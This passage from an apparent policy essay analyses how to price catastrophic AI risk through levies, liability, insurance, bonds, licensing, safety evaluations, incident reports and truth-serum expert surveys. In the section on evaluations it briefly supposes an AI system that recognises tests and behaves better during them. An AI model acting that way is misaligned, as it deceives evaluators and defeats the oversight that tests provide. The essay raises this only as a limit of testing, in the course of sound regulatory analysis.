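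Soares meant this as a principle and did not work out a policy. One commenter tried to calculate a price from a forecast of a 0.38 percent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100. The commenter valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, which gave a price of about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. Another pointed out that some people would refuse to accept a serious risk of death for any amount of money. If everyone had to agree to the price, a single person could block the project.

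A legislature can set a levy without everyone's agreement. One objection is that companies would treat payment as permission to endanger people. The legislature can reduce this risk by stating in the statute that payment is no defence in court. It should also include a savings clause, which preserves existing rights to sue. Weil warned on AXRP that judges sometimes read a new regulatory scheme as replacing tort law unless the statute rules this out.

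The objection still has some force. A developer that has paid $450 million may feel entitled to run the remaining risk, and the public may assume that officials consider the system safe. A law can also forbid some risks however much a developer would pay. Governments tax pollution, for example, but ban certain poisons.

### Where the money goes

The levy gives a developer a reason to be careful because being careful reduces what it pays, however the government spends the money. The safeguard saves the hypothetical developer $450 million in levy whether the government would have spent that money on research, sent it to citizens or used it to reduce the national debt.

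A levy gives a developer less incentive to reduce risk if the money returns to the company that paid it. If the government refunded 90 percent of each developer's levy, the safeguard would save the hypothetical developer only $45 million in levy, so the developer would not buy it. Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers help to choose, with the government contributing more to projects that more developers support. These grants would weaken the incentive only if they paid for work that each developer would have done anyway and developers that paid more also received more.

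The levy would not raise enough to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. At $900 million a year, a fund would take 1,000 years to collect the $900 billion that the hypothetical developer couldn't pay. The levy is also an unreliable source of income. Avi-Yonah observes that an ideal regulatory tax raises nothing, because it stops the behaviour it targets. An agency that relied on the levy for its budget would lose funding whenever developers became safer.

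### A levy that no company can pay

At $10 million a life, extinction would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and the levy has to cover the whole expected harm.

| Chance of extinction | Charge per person | Total levy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 cents | $800 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $800 trillion |

Anthropic could have paid $80 billion from its cash after going public, but few other developers could. No company could pay $8 trillion, so a levy of that size would in effect be a ban, and critics may take it as a sign that the calculation is wrong.

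The valuation is more reasonable for small risks than it looks. The $10 million figure comes from what people pay or accept for small changes in their own risk of death. A person who wants $10 to accept an extra one in a million chance of dying values their life at $10 million. The $80 billion is large because the developer would impose the risk on everyone alive.

The exact figure is open to dispute. It reflects American incomes, and if the average value of a life worldwide were $2 million, the charge for a one in a million risk would fall to $16 billion. If the loss were valued at the commenter's 20 years of economic output, the charge would be only about $2 billion. Counting future generations, which all of these figures leave out, would raise the charge.

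The valuation does fail for large risks. Nobody can infer from the payments people accept for small risks what they would accept for a 1 in 100 chance that everyone dies, and many would refuse any amount. But the authority doesn't need a price in such a case, because it should forbid any system if it believes the risk is anywhere near that high.

A levy can be set correctly even if the developer can't afford it. If a system carries a one in a million risk of extinction and investors won't provide $80 billion to deploy it, its expected profits are probably smaller than its expected harm. Unlike a simple ban, the levy also lets the developer proceed if it makes the system safe enough. Reducing the risk to one in 100 million would lower the levy to $800 million.

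### Benefits to other people

The argument about investors assumes that the developer's profits reflect the system's value, which may not be true. A commenter on Soares's post imagined a project with a 0.38 percent chance of destroying the world and a 99 percent chance of creating a permanent utopia. A premium the developer couldn't afford would stop the project, even though nearly all of the benefit would go to other people.

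The same problem arises at an ordinary scale. Suppose the hypothetical system earns $600 million and also gives other people $400 million of benefits they don't pay for, perhaps by speeding up medical research. With the safeguard, it would leave society $300 million better off, but its developer would abandon it because the $700 million of costs would exceed its earnings.

Weil considers this objection to strict liability and would subsidise the benefits directly instead of excusing the risk. A $400 million subsidy would lead the developer to deploy the system with the safeguard. If the government waived the levy instead, the developer would deploy without the safeguard, and the expected harm would cancel the entire benefit. Weil would excuse the risk only if making developers bear it reduced the benefits by more than it reduced the danger, and the government lacked a more precise way to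 reward them.

This is the right approach in principle, but someone has to estimate the benefits, which may be as hard as estimating the risk. Developers would have an incentive to exaggerate them. In the utopia example, almost any answer is possible, depending on how much the utopia is worth and how likely it is.

### What governments charge developers now

No government appears to charge AI developers for catastrophic risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists catastrophic risk among the harms that might justify a tax, but the American bills and laws it describes have other aims.

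| Measure | What it would charge, or charges | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Stock of large AI companies, once | A public wealth fund |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology companies | Help for workers, infrastructure and the environment |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed AI tax | AI companies, with attention to data centres' energy use | Not limited to one harm |
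| Virginia's data centre tax, approved by lawmakers | Electricity used by data centres | The costs of data centres |

None of these charges would fall if a developer made a catastrophe less likely. Trout's programme is the closest proposal to a levy on expected harm, because it would base its fee on the estimated probability and harm of disasters. Arbel's surcharges for AI that endangers public safety and Avi-Yonah's harm index are less close, because neither sets the charge by the expected harm from a catastrophe.

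Faivre and Cen also suggest taxing the industry to pay for AI oversight. Such a fee depends on what the agency costs. If an office with a $100 million budget split that cost equally among ten developers, each would pay $10 million with or without the safeguard. The office's inspections might make AI safer, but the fee itself would not.

A true levy might be easier to pass through Congress than other safety laws. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster in the Senate. But Senate rules allow members to strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. Opponents could argue that a levy designed to make AI safer is such a provision, especially if it is so high that nobody would ever pay it.

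## What each instrument requires regulators to know

Liability, near-miss damages, insurance, bonds and levies all depend on somebody's estimates, but they need different numbers, or the same numbers at different times.

| Instrument | What someone has to estimate | Who estimates it, and when | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The harm | A court, after the harm | Low awards make developers careless, and awards above a developer's means add nothing |
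| Near-miss damages | The risk of catastrophe and the chance of a near miss | A jury, after a near miss | Random errors mostly cancel, but a shared bias does not |
| Insurance mandate | The amount of cover | The state, before deployment | Too little leaves safeguards unbought, and too much may be impossible to buy |
| Insurance mandate | The risk, with and without safeguards | Insurers, before deployment and at each renewal | A low price rewards safeguards too little, and a high one stops useful systems |
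| Bond | An amount and a trigger | The state, before deployment | A small bond or a badly chosen trigger changes nothing, and a large bond ties up capital |
| Levy | The risk, with and without safeguards, and the harm that liability leaves uncovered | The state, before deployment | A low levy leaves safeguards unbought, and a high one stops useful systems |
| Licence | The risk, the benefits and the cost of safeguards | The state, before deployment | The state permits a harmful system or forbids a useful one |

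### When the regulator gets the risk wrong

Suppose the regulator estimates the hypothetical developer's risk at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. The levy on the harm that liability leaves uncovered is then $90 million, or $45 million with the safeguard. The safeguard also reduces the damages the developer expects to pay by $50 million, so it saves the developer $95 million in total. Because the safeguard costs $200 million, the developer doesn't adopt it.

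If the regulator instead puts the risk at 1 in 100, the levy is $9 billion, or $4.5 billion with the safeguard. A system that earned $3 billion would not go ahead, even though it would leave society $2.3 billion better off with the safeguard.

Which mistake costs more depends on how valuable the system is.

| The system earns | Cost to society if the estimate is ten times too low | Cost to society if the estimate is ten times too high |
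|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $400 million | Nothing, because the system should not go ahead anyway |
| $900 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| $3 billion | $300 million | $2.3 billion |

Smaller mistakes may do no damage. The developer buys the safeguard as long as the regulator's estimate is at least a third of the true risk, and still goes ahead with a system that earns $3 billion if the estimate is up to six times the true risk. For that system, any estimate between about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 160 leads to the right decision. The range is much narrower for a system that earns $900 million, which the developer abandons once the estimate is about 1.4 times the true risk.

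### How mistakes affect the other instruments

An insurer that underestimates the risk by a factor of ten does as much damage as a regulator that sets the levy ten times too low. But the insurer would be charging $90 million for $900 billion of cover on which it should expect to pay out $900 million, so, unlike the regulator, it has a financial reason to get the estimate right. Insurers also need to observe how careful the developer is. Otherwise, Shavell found, compulsory insurance can make injurers less careful.

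The state can also err by requiring too little cover. If it required $30 billion instead of the $300 billion needed in the running example, the safeguard would save the developer only $65 million, and the developer would not buy it.

With a bond, overestimating the risk can produce too little protection. A regulator that knows the true risk is 1 in 1,000 will calculate that the developer must have $400 billion at stake to have reason to buy the safeguard. A regulator that believes the risk is 1 in 100 will calculate that $40 billion is enough. The developer already has $100 billion at stake, so this regulator will not ask for a bond. A regulator could avoid estimating the probability by requiring a bond equal to the whole trillion-dollar loss, but no developer could provide a bond that large.

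Juries can make large mistakes without distorting the developer's decisions, provided their mistakes are random. Suppose a near miss has a 10 percent chance of happening, which makes the right award $9 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $900 million or $17.1 billion. The average award is correct, and the developer can afford either amount. If its system earns $900 million, it buys the safeguard and deploys, which leaves society $200 million better off.

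A levy with the same errors works badly because the developer learns the amount before it decides. A $90 million levy leads it to deploy without the safeguard, and a $1.71 billion levy leads it to abandon a worthwhile system. Regulators therefore need to be accurate in each case, whereas juries only need to be accurate on average. Juries lose this advantage if they all make the same mistake, for instance by relying on the same overconfident experts.

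### How much a failure teaches

Juries also have better information, because they see how the system failed. Suppose that, before deployment, a system has a 90 percent chance of being fairly safe and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is fairly safe, the chance of a near miss is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. If it is dangerous, those chances are 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 1 in 1,000.

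If a near miss then occurs, the chance that the system is dangerous rises from 10 percent to 92 percent, and the best estimate of the risk rises to about 9 in 1,000. A regulator that set the levy before deployment could not have known this.

Weil told AXRP that the question is what the developer should have thought the risk was when it trained and deployed the system. The jury therefore should not simply use the higher figure. The way the system failed may help the jury answer this question, for example by exposing a weakness that ordinary testing would have found. But the jury is still trying to reconstruct an estimate from before the failure, the same estimate the regulator would have had to make.

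A regulator can also learn from a near miss and raise the levy. In this example, the levy would rise from about $900 million to more than $8 billion if the developer kept the system running. The increase would not make up for charging too little earlier, but it would affect the developer's next decision, probably years before a court reached a verdict.

### Shavell's comparison of taxes and liability

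A rough tax can still be better than liability if victims rarely collect damages. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* sets out the conditions, using a model in which each unit of an activity does expected harm *y*, which varies across injurers. The tax authority can't observe *y*, so it taxes every unit at the average. Safer injurers therefore do too little of the activity, and more dangerous ones do too much.

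Under liability, dangerous injurers expect to pay more than safe ones. But victims sue only with probability *q*, so an injurer who causes harm *y* expects to pay only *qy*, and all injurers engage in too much of the harmful activity. Shavell proves that liability is better than the tax only if *q* is above a threshold. The tax is better if injurers are similar enough.

The threshold is easy to calculate if the benefit of each extra unit falls at a steady rate. If the average harm per unit is *μ* and its standard deviation (a measure of how much injurers differ) is *σ*, liability is better when

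*q* > 1 − *σ* / √(*μ*² + *σ*²)

Suppose half of all AI systems do $100 million of expected harm per unit of use and half do $1.7 billion. The average is $900 million and the standard deviation is $800 million, so liability is better if victims sue at least 34 percent of the time. If the systems were more alike, with half doing $800 million of harm and half doing $1 billion, victims would have to sue at least 89 percent of the time for liability to be better.

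Victims would certainly sue the hypothetical developer, but they would collect only a tenth of their losses. This has much the same effect as a *q* of 10 percent, which is below both thresholds. On these figures, even a uniform tax on all systems would control the amount of use better than liability would.

If courts also impose full liability, as Shavell recommends, the tax should be lower than the average expected harm, provided that a technical condition on how benefits fall is met.

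Shavell suggests that taxes suit pollution of the air or large bodies of water, where each unit of a pollutant does similar harm and victims struggle to prove its source. Liability is suited to oil spills and crane accidents, where the danger varies widely and depends on precautions. Frontier AI combines both difficulties, because systems differ in danger as much as oil tankers do and victims of a catastrophe might collect as little as victims of air pollution.

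Injurers may also choose their precautions after the regulator sets the tax. An AI developer could weaken a safeguard with a software update, so the regulator would have to keep checking.

### A model in which developers can test first

Shavell assumes that injurers know how dangerous they are, but AI developers often don't, and they may disagree with the regulator about it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* models a developer that can try its system on a limited number of people before release and withdraw it after the trial. The system's harm grows with the number of users and falls on everyone, and larger trials are more likely to reveal how harmful it is.

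Without regulation, the developer weighs what users will pay against only the small share of the harm that it suffers itself, although the harm to everybody should count. The 2025 version of the paper shows that the developer still makes the best decision for society when the expected harm is very low, but releases systems of intermediate danger that should be held back. Guerreiro and colleagues then ask whether a tax can correct this.

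Suppose 100 million people would each pay $10 for an AI system. Every user would cause the same amount of harm to other people, either $2 or $28, and the regulator thinks the two are equally likely. The expected harm is $15 per user, which exceeds the $10 benefit, so the system should not be released to everyone immediately. A trial would cost society an expected $5 per participant. If it showed that the harm was only $2, release would bring a gain of $800 million. The chance of that result is 50%, so a conclusive trial is worth $400 million before its costs.

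Now suppose the developer is 90 percent sure that the harm is $2. It expects $4.60 of harm per user, so if it had to pay only for actual harm, it would release the system to everybody at once.

An advance tax of $15 per user prevents this, because the developer would lose $5 on each user. It runs a trial instead. If the trial shows low harm, the tax falls to $2 and the developer releases the system. If it shows high harm, the tax rises to $28 and the developer withdraws the system. Both decisions are right, but the developer expects to gain $720 million from a conclusive trial rather than $400 million, so it enrols too many people.

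The regulator could correct the tax if it knew how optimistic the developer was. It can't rely on asking, because the corrected tax is higher for optimists, so every developer would pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues would therefore have the regulator set the size of the trial itself. A tax that took all of a developer's revenue whenever the trial was the wrong size could achieve the same outcome, but it would in effect be a rule dictating the trial's size.

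Limited ability to pay weakens an advance tax less than it weakens liability. In the model, a tax can't exceed the revenue from sales in the same period. A tax on actual harm fails both before and after the trial, because the developer ignores any harm above its revenue. An advance tax still leads to the right decision after the trial, because when it would take all the revenue, society would also want the developer to withdraw the system. But the trial is again too large, even if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. In the example, the developer can pay only $10 of the $15 tax per participant, so it breaks even on each one instead of losing $5.

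The model's objection to a levy is therefore narrower than it first seems. A levy can lead to the right release decision when the regulator has good trial results, but not to the right number of people exposed before those results arrive. This failure matters most if the trial itself could cause a catastrophe.

To choose the right size of trial under the recommended policy, the regulator also has to know what the system is worth to users, how much harm to expect and how quickly trials reveal that harm. The model assumes that the regulator's beliefs are correct and that the developer can undo a release. It leaves out safeguards, so it can't show whether a levy would lead a developer to buy one. If a release can't be undone, for example because anyone can download the system, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should permit release when the expected benefit exceeds the expected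 harm and forbid it otherwise.

Limited trials are practical in some industries. More than 50 financial regulators let firms try new products on a small number of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

The best policy depends heavily on the details of the model. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, roughly agree with them about the risk and can pay damages. Testing and approval become more attractive when those conditions fail.

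### Licensing the system instead of pricing the risk

Licensing requires a regulator to know a system's benefits as well as its risk, which is a problem for Weil's suggestion that a regulator able to price the risk could simply license the system. The licensing office would have to find out what the safeguard costs and whether the hypothetical system earns more than $700 million, the cost of the safeguard plus the remaining harm.

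The developer has these figures but has little reason to report them honestly. If its system earned $600 million, it could tell the licensing office that the system was worth $5 billion without paying anything for the exaggeration. Under a levy, exaggerating would not help, because the developer has to pay $450 million even with the safeguard in place and will do so only if the system earns enough.

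Licensing doesn't protect against mistakes about the risk, either. A licensing office that believed the risk was 1 in 10,000 would calculate that the safeguard cost $200 million and prevented only $50 million of expected harm. It would permit the system without the safeguard, and a developer facing a levy based on the same estimate would also leave the safeguard out. If the office believed the risk was 1 in 100, it would forbid the system that earns $3 billion, which a levy based on that estimate would also stop. Under licensing, regulators can also misjudge the benefits.

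Weil accepts a similar argument about insurance. He told AXRP that licensing would work well if the regulator chose only the amount of cover, based on the worst harm the AI system could do. The developer could then deploy if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. Weil thinks this would be a good test of whether the benefits exceed the costs, and trusts it more than a government decision to permit or forbid deployment. A levy tests the developer's willingness to pay in the same way, except that the government estimates the risk instead of an insurer. Weil's real objection is therefore that governments will estimate it badly.

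That objection also applies to detailed safety rules. Weil points out that to write them well, regulators need to estimate the risk, how much each rule reduces it, what compliance costs and how much innovation it prevents.

Licensing is better than a levy when the developer's earnings are a poor guide to the system's value. For example, a regulator might know that a system would greatly benefit people who don't pay for it, or that the developer's profits would come mostly from taking its rivals' customers. A licence also makes sense when the regulator is confident that the risk is unacceptable but can't say whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10.

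### What evaluations and audits can measure

Direct testing can't measure a risk as small as the one in the running example. Suppose people use the system a billion times a year and any use could start the catastrophe. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is then a risk of one in a trillion per use. Testers who see no failures in *n* random trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the risk per use is below one in a trillion, they would need about three trillion trials without a failure. Even then, the result would be misleading if the system recognised the tests and behaved better during them.

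Evaluators can break the risk into parts, as Weil suggests for punitive damages, but the uncertainties multiply. Suppose they estimate a 10 percent chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe and a 1 percent chance that a model with that capability would cause one. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the risk could be anywhere from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 110, and the levy anywhere from $100 million to about $8 billion.

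The effect of a safeguard is easier to measure than the overall risk. If 200 out of 1,000 simulated attacks succeed without it and 100 succeed with it, the safeguard roughly halves the success rate of those attacks. A regulator could use such tests to decide how much to reduce each developer's levy. But it would still have to guess what the levy should be before any reduction, and real attackers might use methods the testers hadn't tried.

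Auditors can also check simpler facts, such as whether the safeguard is switched on and whether staff can turn it off without permission. But Faivre and Cen warn that the tools for auditing and evaluating AI are still immature and that governments struggle to compete with companies for people who can use them. Taxes on AI could pay for the staff, but the government would need some of those staff before it could set a levy, so it would have to fund the first few years another way.

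### What incident reports can add

Reports of real incidents avoid some of the weaknesses of tests. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A regulator could use the reports to estimate how often near misses happen and which kinds of system cause them.

The information would come slowly if near misses were rare. If each of ten developers had a 1 percent chance of a near miss each year, the regulator should expect about one report in ten years, compared with one a year if the chance were 10 percent. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from the rate of near misses, the regulator would still have to judge how many near misses occur for each catastrophe, which no report can contain.

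A levy would also give developers a reason to hide incidents. In the earlier example, a near miss raised the proper levy by more than $7 billion, but California fines developers at most $1 million per violation of its reporting law. If the state discovered half of all hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding this one would have to be almost $15 billion to remove the incentive. The state could also reward employees who reported incidents, which would make hiding them riskier.

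### Asking experts with a truth serum

Trout's survey of experts and developers would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards people for answering honestly even when nobody can check the answers. Drazen Prelec published it in 2004. It works as follows:

1. Each expert chooses an answer, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance that a given kind of system causes a disaster within a year.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer.
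3. The agency compares the actual share for each answer with the typical prediction.
4. Experts score points if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, and lose points if it is less common.
5. They also score better the more accurate their predictions were.
6. The agency pays them according to their total score.

The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its typical predicted share. Suppose 100 experts respond like this:

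| Answer | Actual share | Typical prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 45% | 60% | −0.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 25% | +0.34 |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 15% | +0.29 |

The scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 will usually expect that view to be more common than other people predict. The honest answer therefore offers the best chance of a high score, as long as the expert believes most other people are also answering honestly.

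Trout thinks the survey would have several advantages over government inspection. It should be cheaper, and it would combine information that many people hold. It would also let developers reveal how dangerous they think a system is without revealing the secrets behind that judgment.

The developers' answers are the hardest to trust, because a low estimate reduces their fees. Trout suggests making the survey payments large enough to outweigh this incentive. Alternatively, the agency could ignore a developer's own answer when it calculates that developer's fee. Developers could then not lower their own fees by understating the risk, and they would gain by raising their competitors' fees.

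But a developer that wants to raise its competitors' fees has a reason to exaggerate. Ignoring its answer would also remove the best-informed opinion about its own system. Trout's main protection is to make sure that most respondents are experts with no financial interest in the result. Such experts may be hard to find, because many of the leading ones work for developers, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them.

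### How collusion could defeat the survey

The median answer in the table is 1 in 1,000, so an agency that used it would set the hypothetical developer's levy at $900 million. If ten experts who believe the 1 in 1,000 estimate secretly agreed to say 1 in 10,000, the share of experts giving the lowest answer would rise to 55 percent, and the median would fall to 1 in 10,000 and the levy to $90 million.

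The scoring system discourages experts from colluding to give the lowest answer, but only until enough of them join. An expert who gives the lowest answer instead of the honest one loses 0.62 points when no one colludes, but only 0.09 points when there are ten colluders. With 15, the lowest answer scores zero and the honest answer scores −0.22, so an expert gains 0.22 points by lying.

If an agency used the average instead of the median, the ten colluders would reduce the levy by only $81 million. But the average in the table is about 2.4 in 1,000, mostly because of the 20 experts who said 1 in 100, so the levy would be about $2.2 billion, more than twice as high as with the median. A legislature would have to choose between the two methods in advance, and its choice could affect the levy more than whether any one expert is honest.

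Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion and pay modest rewards to whistleblowers. Trout would also bar participants from surveying other experts shortly before the official survey, since they could use the results to pick a high-scoring answer instead of giving their own opinion. To deter a developer that could save $810 million through collusion and had a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $1.6 billion.

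Trout reports that existing studies of the truth serum are consistent with the theory but says the method needs more testing. Even a survey that worked perfectly would show only what experts believe. If they all thought the risk was ten times lower than it was, they would score well and the levy would be ten times too low. The agency could partly guard against this by also asking the experts to predict near misses over the next year and giving more weight to those whose predictions came true.
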